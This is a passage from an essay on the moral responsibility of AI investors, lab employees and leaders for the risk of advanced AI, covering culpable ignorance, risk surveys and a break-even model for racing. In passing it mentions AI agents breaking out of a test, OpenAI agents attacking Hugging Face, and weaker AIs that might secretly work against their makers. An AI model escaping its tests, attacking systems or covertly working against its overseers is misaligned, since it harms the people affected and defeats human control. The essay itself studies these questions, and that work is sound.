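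He has since defended the investment against critics. He says Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, and he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. He concedes that having investors who cared about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit. He also concedes that the criticism is fair if people should choose as though they were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way.

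Tallinn says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He thinks the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do well. This is a good reason to own AI shares, but not to lead a lab's first big funding round. Buying shares in a listed chip maker from other investors would have served the same purpose without giving any lab new money or his approval. To justify leading the round, he has to argue that it gave him influence over the lab, and by his own account that influence fell short.

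Wei Dai, a computer scientist who worries about AI risk, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in its favour.

### What did Anthropic tell its early supporters?

Some early supporters believed that Anthropic would not advance the frontier by releasing models more capable than its rivals' best. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, also invested in the 2021 round. After talking to Amodei, he reportedly had the impression that Anthropic had a policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen, who talked to Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones. The dispute became public in 2024, when Anthropic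 released Claude 3, which many people thought at least matched anything its rivals had released.

Anthropic employees have replied that this was never an explicit commitment, though it may have described the company's strategy for a time. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy tied limits on its progress to its own safeguards, not to what rivals had released. When Anthropic announced the 2021 funding round, Amodei said the company aimed to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them, though it expected to focus on research at first. Sceptics add that commercial investors would hardly have invested billions if they had expected Anthropic to offer only inferior products.

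Amodei may have given an assurance and broken it, or described an intention that changed when ChatGPT made the market more competitive. His listeners may have heard what they hoped to hear. Two people formed much the same impression, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely but doesn't prove that he made a promise.

If Amodei knowingly left supporters with a false impression, he wronged them even if he never promised anything, and even if pushing the frontier turned out to be the right decision. Investors who relied on that impression would have an excuse for investing, but only a partial one, because someone who thinks human survival may depend on a condition should get it in writing. The excuse would also cover only what they did before they learned the truth. After Claude 3, they had to decide whether to object publicly, use their remaining influence, or sell.

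### Commercial backers and the stock market

Most of the money in the race comes from investors who want a return. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing, the largest initial public offering on record, and another $26 billion by selling shares privately to technology companies. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and ended the first day at $97.17. The shares briefly fell below the $83 offer price on 24 November and closed at $91.88 on 27 November, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised $75 billion in its listing in June. OpenAI may list in 2027.

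Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the buyers in the private sale included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft. Several of them also sell Anthropic chips or computing power, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as sales. Google also competes with Anthropic. In principle, owning part of a rival weakens a lab's incentive to race, because the lab loses less when the rival gets ahead, but Google and Anthropic still release new models rapidly.

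Commercial investors can't claim they weren't warned about the risks of advanced AI. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* notes that Anthropic acknowledged in its listing filing that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks without proper safeguards. People who buy the shares after such a warning have accepted a risk to their own money, but they haven't obtained anyone else's consent to a risk of extinction.

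Ordinary savers deserve hardly any blame, because their contribution is tiny and mostly involuntary. An analytics firm cited by Khaleej Times estimates that index funds will buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, so many people will own a little of Anthropic through their pensions without having decided to. The managers who design these funds and vote their shares bear more responsibility.

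A public company may feel more pressure to grow, and Anthropic staff already describe commercial pressure. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes a post by Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there. Marks named commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals among the reasons AI companies keep building despite the danger. But the founders hold a majority of the votes, so they can't say that shareholders forced them to race. Suppliers and lenders may be harder to ignore. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of its commitments within twelve months, so a long pause could be very expensive.

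### Does profit taint a stake?

According to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, Tallinn invested about $60 million in Anthropic in total, and Forbes estimates that his stake was worth $15.6 billion at the offer price, 260 times as much. NDTV Profit cites a report that he hadn't expected to profit. If so, he didn't invest out of greed. An investment also doesn't become wrong because it later does well.

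Profit can still distort what an investor does next. If a new law cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, Tallinn would lose about $1.5 billion. He has nonetheless called for governments to cap the computing power that companies use to train new models. Other people in his position might more easily persuade themselves that the law was badly drafted.

Promising the money to charity helps less than it seems to. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and the company has set aside about 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* (2026) reports that these and other commitments would devote roughly a fifth of the company to the public good. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding. Even if they keep them, someone who expects to save lives with $10 billion has a strong, unselfish reason to want the share price to rise.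 Taxpayers also bear part of the cost of the donations. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that founders who donate shares can deduct their full market value and avoid the tax they would owe if they sold the shares first.

The same conflict can affect recipients of the money. Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, depends on a large grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of such funding depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. If so, groups that criticise the labs will have more to spend when the labs do well.

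Removing the profit motive wouldn't end the race. According to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, Altman took no shares in OpenAI and now regrets it. OpenAI has still competed as hard as any other lab.

### What should employees do with their shares?

An employee who refuses shares makes the other owners, including the founders, slightly richer. If she accepts the shares and donates them, a charity gets the money instead. But until she sells or donates them, she will lose money if she says something that hurts the company. Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he planned to live so that he would be comfortable if he quit or his shares lost value. He added that he already owned shares in other companies that benefit from AI, so turning down Anthropic's would not have removed the conflict of interest.

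Selling quickly reduces the conflict, but employees can't always do it. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, while most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Under American insider-trading law, an employee who discovers a serious danger that the company hasn't made public also generally can't sell first and warn people afterwards. A sensible precaution is to arrange a fixed schedule of sales or gifts before she knows of any such problem.

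Shares can also keep people from leaving. Coxon told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he quit Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, or become his to keep. His warning is therefore hard to explain as an attempt to raise the company's value. But he still had shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

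At Stanford on 9 November, a political scientist asked Coxon why he hadn't given up his shares. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said that he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He added that he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. This is the replaceability argument again, and it fails here because donating the shares would give money to people who could use it to reduce the danger, even though it might not affect OpenAI.

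A few days later he changed his mind. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), which carries an interview with the news agency AFP, confirms that he has committed to donate the full value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations. He hasn't said which ones or how much the shares are worth. Until he parts with the shares, the organisations he chooses will get more if OpenAI does well. If OpenAI lets him transfer the shares now, he could end his own stake in its success without waiting for it to go public.

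## Does sincere disbelief in the danger excuse a developer?

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner knows that the ship was not very well built and has often needed repairs, and he has begun to doubt that it is safe. An overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that the ship has come through many storms, trusts in Providence and stops suspecting the builders, until he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance. Clifford finds him guilty of the passengers' deaths despite his sincerity, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

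The Spectator, replying to Clifford in January 1877, argued that the shipowner's belief was wrong because his motive was selfish, and contrasted him with a friend who trusts the ship and intends to sail in her. AI developers resemble both men, because they profit from the technology and a catastrophe would kill them too. Those who say there is no danger therefore probably mean it. But their sincerity doesn't show that they have checked whether the technology is safe, and the other people at risk never agreed to rely on their judgement.

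### Blame for not knowing

The philosopher Holly Smith gave the standard analysis of such cases in her 1983 paper "Culpable Ignorance". She separates two acts. In the first, which she calls a benighting act, a person fails to learn something they ought to. Later, because of that failure, they do something wrong without realising it.

Suppose an engineer skips a briefing on a new model's dangerous abilities to finish other work. A month later she approves the model's release, sincerely thinking it is safe, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital. She is to blame for skipping the briefing. Philosophers disagree about whether she is also to blame for the release.

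Smith argues that a developer who skipped a safety briefing and then approved a dangerous model isn't to blame for the release, because she meant well and no bad desire led her to approve it. She also seems no worse than a colleague who skipped the same briefing but never had to approve anything. On the opposite view, she is fully to blame, because she brought her ignorance on herself and so can't use it as a defence. On a third view, she is partly to blame for the release, though less than someone who attended the briefing and approved the model anyway. Most people would probably say this, but defenders of this view have to explain how blame for skipping the briefing carries over to the later approval, which had no bad motive.

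The choice between these views matters less for someone who works at a lab for years. The engineer missed one briefing, and her mistake was in the past by the time of the release. A developer who has never looked into whether AI is dangerous could do so on any working day, so her failure to inquire continues for as long as she does the work. She is to blame for it on all three views.

### The argument that most ignorance excuses

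Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen think people are rarely to blame for their ignorance. Suppose it is wrong to build frontier models, and a developer doesn't know this. On their account, she is to blame for building them only if she is to blame for not knowing. She can't choose what to believe, so she is to blame for not knowing only if she is to blame for something she did or failed to do earlier, such as not reading a report. But if it never occurred to her that she ought to read the report, she was ignorant then too, and the same question arises about that ignorance. So she is to blame for building the models only if at some point she knew what she ought to do and didn't do it, which philosophers call akrasia.

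FitzPatrick's *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) sets out Rosen's version of the argument in ten steps. Rosen concludes that we can never be confident that akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement) occurred, so we should suspend judgement about whether anyone is to blame. Zimmerman defended his own version again in a 2022 book, which Robichaud reviewed in *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility* (2025).

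FitzPatrick replies that akrasia is often easy to recognise. When he eats a third bowl of ice cream in a week, he knows at the time that he shouldn't. People who feel guilty while they act usually believe they are doing wrong. A developer who feels uneasy and changes the subject whenever a friend mentions AI risk may believe this too.

FitzPatrick also denies that blame has to start with akrasia. His example is Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who believes he is only being aggressive within the rules. FitzPatrick holds Potter responsible if he could have known better but didn't because he was arrogant, lazy or incurious, even if he never noticed these faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives Neil Levy's objection that Potter sees no reason to reconsider, so we can't reasonably expect him to. This objection seems weaker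 for AI developers. Potter can dismiss his critics as people who don't understand business, but a developer can't easily dismiss her own chief executive's warnings as uninformed about AI.

Other philosophers think a person can be blamed if they should and could have known better. In an example from George Sher, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children, gets caught up in a long dispute at the school, and forgets the dog. She isn't malicious and never decided to take a risk, but most people would blame her. If they are right, Rosen and Zimmerman's requirement is too strict.

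### Mistakes about facts and mistakes about morals

Two developers might both say that the danger doesn't worry them. One thinks there is practically no chance that AI will kill everyone. The other thinks there is a 5% chance, but that the risk is worth taking because AI could cure diseases. The first may be mistaken about the facts, and the second may be mistaken about whether taking that risk is morally acceptable.

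Rosen and Zimmerman treat these mistakes alike and think either can excuse a person. Rosen's example is an ancient slaveholder who lived when nobody suggested that slavery was wrong. Rosen thinks the man was blameless because he had not formed his beliefs carelessly.

Rosen thinks it is unfair to blame someone who blamelessly sees no moral reason to act differently. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Harman (2011) disagrees. She accepts that someone who puts cyanide in a friend's coffee, reasonably thinking it is sugar, may be blameless. But she describes a ruthless businessman who is troubled by criticism, discusses it at length with his brother and others, and honestly concludes that his methods are good for the economy. Harman thinks he is still to blame. In her view, we ought to believe the moral truths that bear on what we do, and one explanation for his blame is that he cares too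 little about the people he hurts. She does accept that some people are unlucky in the circumstances that gave them their moral views.

The second developer needs an excuse only if it is wrong to impose a 5% risk of extinction on people who haven't agreed to it, and on Harman's view he then has none. Rosen might excuse him, but less readily than he would excuse the slaveholder, because the developer has heard the objection many times.

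People don't always know which kind of belief they hold. The belief that the risk is acceptable, for example, might rest on a factual belief about how many lives AI will save. One way to find out is to ask separately how big the risk is and how big a risk would be tolerable. Most of the national security experts surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey. A developer who answered both questions as most of these experts did would be admitting that she disagrees with her own work.

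### What researchers and lab staff believe

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. For the latest round, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a year earlier the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, from 1,321 answers.

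People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median answer was around 50%, probably in part because worried people had chosen to come. But non-response can't explain all of the concern. About half of the 1,489 researchers who answered some version of the AI Impacts question gave at least 10%. Even if everyone else invited thinks the risk is zero, about 760 published researchers, or 4% of those invited, think it is at least 10%.

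Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. The same researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be fully automated until 2098. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many of the questions took the existential risk view for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only about 3% of researchers raised existential risk, in universities and industry alike, though more of them worried about controlling future systems. These results are compatible, because a researcher can put the risk at 10% when asked and still worry mostly about other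 things.

A smaller survey from October 2026 had similar results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 64% of 103 researchers found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 7.8% found it not at all plausible, and nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

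Frontier lab staff are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts survey because their companies now publish less, but several have given their own estimates. In a 2023 interview, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at between 10% and 25%, including the risk from people misusing AI. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at over 10%. He later said that he thinks the risk from present models is low and that he is worried about superintelligence, according to the Financial Express (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former lab employees. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the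 chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10%.

These numbers are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that an estimate of 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (quoted in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that experts' estimates range from almost zero to near certainty, partly because they mean different things by "doom".

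Nolan reports a remark by Samuel Marks about AI developers that may matter more to an ordinary employee than any percentage: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". There may be an innocent explanation, since people who worried about AI founded some of these companies and hired others like themselves. Still, a junior developer often assumes that the people above her have looked into the danger and found it under control, but if Marks is right, they have looked into it and are more worried than she is.

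### The sceptics' case

By late 2026, almost everyone at a frontier lab had heard that AI might be dangerous. A developer can still reject the arguments for this, as some distinguished researchers do.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and have little understanding of the physical world. He also thinks intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. In his view, humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and engineers can give AI systems different goals. He expects AI to become safe the way jet engines did, through years of design and testing, and thinks it makes little sense to regulate a machine that nobody knows how to build yet.

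His opponents answer that a system could seek power even if power isn't its goal, because power is useful for almost any goal. They also doubt that engineers can choose a system's goals so precisely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers grow neural networks without knowing what goes on inside them, and that the goals a system learns in training won't reliably match what its makers intended. Testing also works for jet engines partly because people survive to learn from the crashes.

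Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that works on automating jobs with AI, wrote a reply to that book because critics kept telling them that their work would destroy the world. They chose it as the closest thing to a standard case for doom, and object that it contains far less evidence than its title suggests. They have an obvious financial interest in being right. But unlike the shipowner, they looked for the best case against them and answered it in public, where others can point out their mistakes.

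If sceptics like these are wrong, they will have a much better excuse than people who never looked into the danger. Even Clifford would not blame a shipowner who had the ship properly inspected, got a good report, and lost it to a hidden flaw.

### How sure would a developer have to be?

A sceptic may still take the danger more seriously than she realises. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that the risk of extinction from AI is zero, and thinks that if she is wrong about that, the risk is 5%. Her overall estimate is then:

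`(0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5%) = 0.5%`

That is 1 in 200, about the chance of rolling three sixes in a row, and it amounts to 40 million expected deaths. If she is 99% sure, the expected toll is still 4 million. To get the risk down to one in a million, she would have to be 99.998% sure that there is no risk, which is a lot to claim when hundreds of published researchers disagree. A commenter under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a 2025 post by Nate Soares, recalled that even Quintin Pope, a prominent critic of the arguments for doom, had put the risk at around 1%.

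This half a per cent is the risk from the whole industry, and her own work adds only a small part of it. But the figure undermines the excuse that she didn't believe there was any danger. Harman imagines Alice, who spoons something into Bob's coffee while thinking it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide. It is cyanide, and nobody, not even Rosen, would excuse Alice because she didn't know that.

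A 1 in 200 chance is much smaller than Alice's. But if she had 200 jars and knew that one held cyanide, she still shouldn't pick one at random to sweeten Bob's coffee. She might be right to do it if the other 199 held a medicine he badly needed. Similarly, the benefits of AI may be worth a 1 in 200 risk. But a developer who argues this way is trying to justify the risk, and no longer says that she saw no danger.

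### Looking into it fairly

Clifford imagines a man who says he is too busy to study a difficult question, and replies that the man should then have no time to believe. A busy developer can suspend judgement about the danger, but she would then be uncertain, like Alice.

Nobody can investigate every worry, and Rosen asks only for the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take. A prudent person takes more care when their work could do more harm. It would be excessive to expect a teacher to spend a month reading about AI risk, but not to expect it of a researcher who spends all year making models more capable.

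A developer who has had time to think about the danger may still misjudge it, because her pay and friendships can depend on what she concludes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Susan, whose libertarian friends tell her that she needn't pay her taxes. Their arguments don't really convince her, but she wants to fit in, so she persuades herself that they are right, though part of her still believes that not paying is wrong. Many philosophers would hold her responsible because at some level she knew better. A developer whose friends all work at the same lab, and whose savings are in its shares, has stronger reasons than Susan to persuade herself that her work is safe.

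Clifford doubts that anyone who wants to believe something can investigate it fairly. If so, it isn't enough for a developer to try to be objective. She could explain her reasons to someone outside the industry who has nothing to gain from agreeing with her. She could also write down, before her lab tests its next model, which results would make her more worried. If one of those results occurs and she finds a reason to dismiss it, she has some reason to distrust her own judgement. A developer who had said that AI agents would never break out of a test should have revised at least some of her views when OpenAI's did so in July 2026.

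These pressures can also lead people to believe in the danger. At a lab where everyone talks about extinction, a newcomer may come to fear it in order to fit in. Palisade Research, the non-profit that interviewed the twelve lab employees, admits that it found them through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the twelve, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

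Critics of the labs have a duty to inquire as well. Clifford's essay includes a less famous story about islanders who, without properly examining the evidence, accuse a religious group of stealing children. An official commission clears the accused, but Clifford thinks the accusers would have acted just as badly if the charge had been true. Anyone who accuses a developer of wilful blindness should first find out what she has read and why she disagrees with it.

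### Is failing to inquire a grave fault?

Readers of Soares's post argued in 2025 about how harshly to judge lab employees who haven't made this effort. One reader, who did capabilities work at Anthropic, objected to calling these employees evil. He wrote that most of them don't think their work has the harms that critics see in it. He agreed that many are guilty of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, and that this may be their main moral failing, but he thought most people would fail in the same way.

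Another commenter answered that most people don't fail in this way, because they don't work at AI labs. He argued that someone clever and ambitious enough to gain power has a duty to make sure she uses it well. He added that ignorance doesn't end a person's responsibility. If you work hard for a company that turns out to be a scam, you owe its victims some help even if you never suspected anything. A third commenter pointed out that AI staff have heard the warnings from their own chief executives, so they can't plead ignorance as workers in other harmful industries might.

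The example of the scam shows that people can owe repair without being to blame, so it doesn't settle how bad the failure to inquire is. But the second commenter is right that a fault can be both common and grave. Most drivers have glanced at a phone at the wheel, so we don't think someone who does it is a monster, but we would be much angrier with a pilot who did it while landing a full plane. A developer's incuriosity may be an ordinary character trait and still be a serious wrong in someone with her job.

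### Believing in the danger and building anyway

The Anthropic employee also wrote that he thought his own work reduced the risk of extinction, but that there was about a 25% chance it was a horrible mistake. If it was, he can't claim that he never considered the possibility. Neither can Amodei or Hubinger, who have also warned others of a serious danger and continued their work anyway.

A developer who never thought about the danger is already to blame for not looking into it, and if building turns out to be justified, she can't take credit for having had a good reason. So developers who admit the danger aren't necessarily worse off than she is. If they were, it might seem unfair, and labs would have a reason to keep their staff ignorant.

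Developers who believe in the danger can't use disbelief as an excuse. They need a justification for building AI despite the risk, and the usual one is that somebody worse would otherwise build it first. They can still make honest mistakes about other facts, such as how much their safety work achieves. If their mistake is moral, Rosen might excuse them, but Harman would not.

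## May a lab race to keep AI out of worse hands?

Labs that say somebody worse would otherwise build AI first are making a lesser-evil argument. They grant that their work is risky but claim that the world is safer with them in the race. This differs from the replaceability argument, in which a developer claims to make no difference.

Anthropic calls itself a calculated bet in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Its reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. OpenAI made a related argument in its 2018 charter, that it must be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affects society because advocacy alone would not be enough. Elon Musk said when he launched xAI in 2023 that he would pause AI if he could, but this wasn't realistic, so he would try to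 build it well.

Amodei made this argument about authoritarian powers in September 2026, though he also said that building AI too fast is reckless. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he doesn't want any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies.

Two months later, Amodei gave a version of the argument that depends less on winning. He said Anthropic tries to make rivals safer by example, which he calls a race to the top, and denied that it is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits do this. He admits that a leading lab has more of this influence but also speeds up the whole field.

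### Could the benefits be enough by themselves?

Carlsmith thinks only the prospect of somebody else building superintelligence could justify trying to build it now. He takes the medical and economic benefits seriously but doesn't think they justify the present risk, because nobody has an adequate plan for keeping such a system under control. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have weaker AIs solve the problem quickly, although those AIs may be faulty or secretly work against their makers. He adds that people can use the argument about other builders for bad reasons, such as wanting to be involved.

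Matthew Barnett, one of the three company founders who replied to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks the benefits do support going fast. He gives a lot of weight to people alive now, and for them he finds the case for speed fairly strong. He also cares about the distant future, but he doesn't see it as a clear reason to delay, because he thinks we know too little about what will make the world better in millions of years. He concludes that speeding up AI is morally acceptable if developers take adequate safety measures. His argument would apply even if a lab had no rivals.

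Some rough arithmetic shows where the two disagree. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose, generously, that finished AI would prevent all these deaths. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would then save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is 10% and a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, the risk falls by one point and waiting is better. If the risk is 0.5%, even removing it completely wouldn't justify a year's delay.

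Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger for people who think the danger is small. A lab leader who puts the risk at 10% or more can't easily use it, especially if he agrees with Amodei that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Carlsmith thinks even someone entirely selfish would probably do better to wait at least a few years.

### A break-even test

Suppose that a rival will win if a careful lab stays out, and that the rival's win carries a risk R of catastrophe. If the careful lab enters, it wins with probability s, and its win carries a lower risk C. Entering also adds x to the overall risk, perhaps because it speeds up the field or leads rivals to cut corners.

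If the lab stays out, the risk is R. If it enters, the risk is:

`(1 − s) × R + s × C + x = R − s(R − C) + x`

So the lab lowers the risk by entering only if:

`x < s(R − C)`

If R is 20%, C is 10% and s is 30%, the lab does good as long as it adds less than 3 percentage points to the risk. But if C is really 18%, the limit is 0.6 points. If losing a year of preparation adds one point to the risk, as in earlier examples, a lab with a 10% risk could bring powerful AI forward by almost three years and still make the world safer, while a lab with an 18% risk could bring it forward by only about seven months.

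The table gives the limit on x, in percentage points, for other values when R is 20%.

| | s = 10% | s = 30% | s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C = 10%** | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| **C = 15%** | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| **C = 18%** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

A lab can't simply maximize its chance of winning, because it often raises that chance by spending less time on safety. If its chance of winning rises from 30% to 50% but its own risk rises from 10% to 15%, the limit falls from 3 points to 2.5. Going faster has probably also increased x.

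R has to be the risk from whoever would win in the careful lab's place. If Anthropic dropped out, OpenAI or Google would be more likely to benefit than a Chinese company, since they are closer to the front. Fear of authoritarian governments is a reason for democracies to stay ahead, but it is a reason for Anthropic to race only if the other American labs would lose without it. There are also other ways to stay ahead. Amodei supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and if those restrictions work, American labs have less need to hurry.

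How far R and C differ depends on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an older essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that nobody came to rule the world by getting electricity or cars first, because other countries soon caught up. Being first would matter enormously if an AI improved itself to godlike powers overnight, but the essay argues that its makers would then have no chance to correct it. On this view, R and C are both low if AI is an ordinary technology and both very high if it improves that suddenly. The lesser-evil argument works best between these extremes, where progress is fast enough for a lead to matter and slow enough for care to help. Amodei seems to think we are in this middle case, since he thinks AI has begun to help build its successors but that careful choices can still make the risks very small.

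The test can also include his race to the top. If the careful lab's example lowers the risk from a rival's win by d, the limit on x becomes s(R − C) + (1 − s)d. If s is still 30% and d is one point, the limit rises from 3 points to 3.7 for a lab with a 10% risk, and from 0.6 to 1.3 for a lab with an 18% risk. The second lab would do more good by example (0.7 points) than by winning (0.6 points).

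But a lab can also set an example from second place, where it may add less to the race, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He notes that Amodei concedes a lab doesn't have to lead to set an example. He also thinks that Anthropic prompts its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low to make this a good trade.

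### Can every lab be the careful one?

Suppose one lab is already building AI with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and three others are considering entering the race. Each thinks that it has a 30% chance of winning, that its win would carry only a 10% risk, and that its entry would add two percentage points to the overall risk. Each therefore expects to lower the risk by a net one point, so all three enter. If none of them is actually safer than the first lab, they have raised the risk from 20% to 26%.

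These mistakes are unlikely to cancel out, because labs that overrate their own safety have more reason to enter. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the member who most overestimates the benefits tends to be the one who acts. Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith heard concerns that its staff were overconfident about how much the company would prioritize safety over ordinary commercial incentives, though he found this hard to judge from outside.

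One lab may still be safer than the others. It could show that it believes the lesser-evil argument by being willing to help a more careful rival win. OpenAI's charter makes a similar promise. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The promise is a good one, although OpenAI decides which rivals qualify.

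When a lab races because it fears its rivals, it also gives them a reason to fear it. Bradley and Saad (2025) discuss this in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, using an imaginary company that emulates a human brain on a computer. The emulation, Emma, is very probably conscious. To make her safe and useful, the company deceives her, makes her suffer and erases copies of her. It could defend itself by saying that less ethical companies would otherwise build emulations first and treat them even worse.

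Bradley and Saad reply that this defence is "perversely self-fulfilling". If every company acts on it, they strengthen the competition each of them fears, whereas if they all rejected it, the competition would ease and they would have less need of the defence. Bradley and Saad admit that this may not be decisive, because the ethics of technological races is difficult, but they think the leading company has a special burden to avoid contributing to a dangerous race.

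The objection also applies to labs that risk a catastrophe, because the circularity depends only on how companies react to each other. The example concerns the mistreatment of emulations, which differs from exposing the public to a risk. Emma's makers harm her deliberately, mostly for other people's benefit, while the public might gain from AI.

Carlsmith answers a similar objection by arguing that some competitors would keep racing whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic can't stop them by behaving as it wishes everyone would. This is a good reply about those competitors, but not about any that would slow down if Anthropic did, and a lab has to include their reactions in x. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all publicly supported a slower pace, so it would be odd for each to assume he can't influence the other two.

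### Who gave the labs permission?

Even a lab that passes the break-even test exposes eight billion people to a risk of death, and hardly any of them have agreed to it.

We don't usually need everyone's consent before we put them at risk, or nobody could drive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that we may expose a person to a risk if this is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also travel by road, and drivers have to pass a test and carry insurance. AI has no comparable system yet. People may benefit from AI, but they haven't agreed on how to share the benefits or how careful the builders must be. The risk also isn't equally worth taking for everyone. A man of 85 with cancer might accept a 10% risk of extinction for the chance of a cure, while his healthy granddaughter would have much more to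 lose.

A lab could argue that this is an emergency. If a bus driver faints, a passenger may grab the wheel without taking a vote. But the AI race has gone on for years, which is long enough to ask people what they want.

The lab could also argue that people would agree if it asked them, since anyone would prefer a 19% risk to a 20% risk. This is plausible if the lab's numbers are right, but people would want someone independent to check the numbers first. They might also ask why nobody had offered them the option of waiting. Carlsmith thinks the solution in principle is for governments and companies to make sure nobody builds superintelligence until we understand much better how to do it safely.

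In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei decide how fast AI should go. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. Carlsmith goes further and thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. Ideally, he would not want any single government in that position either.

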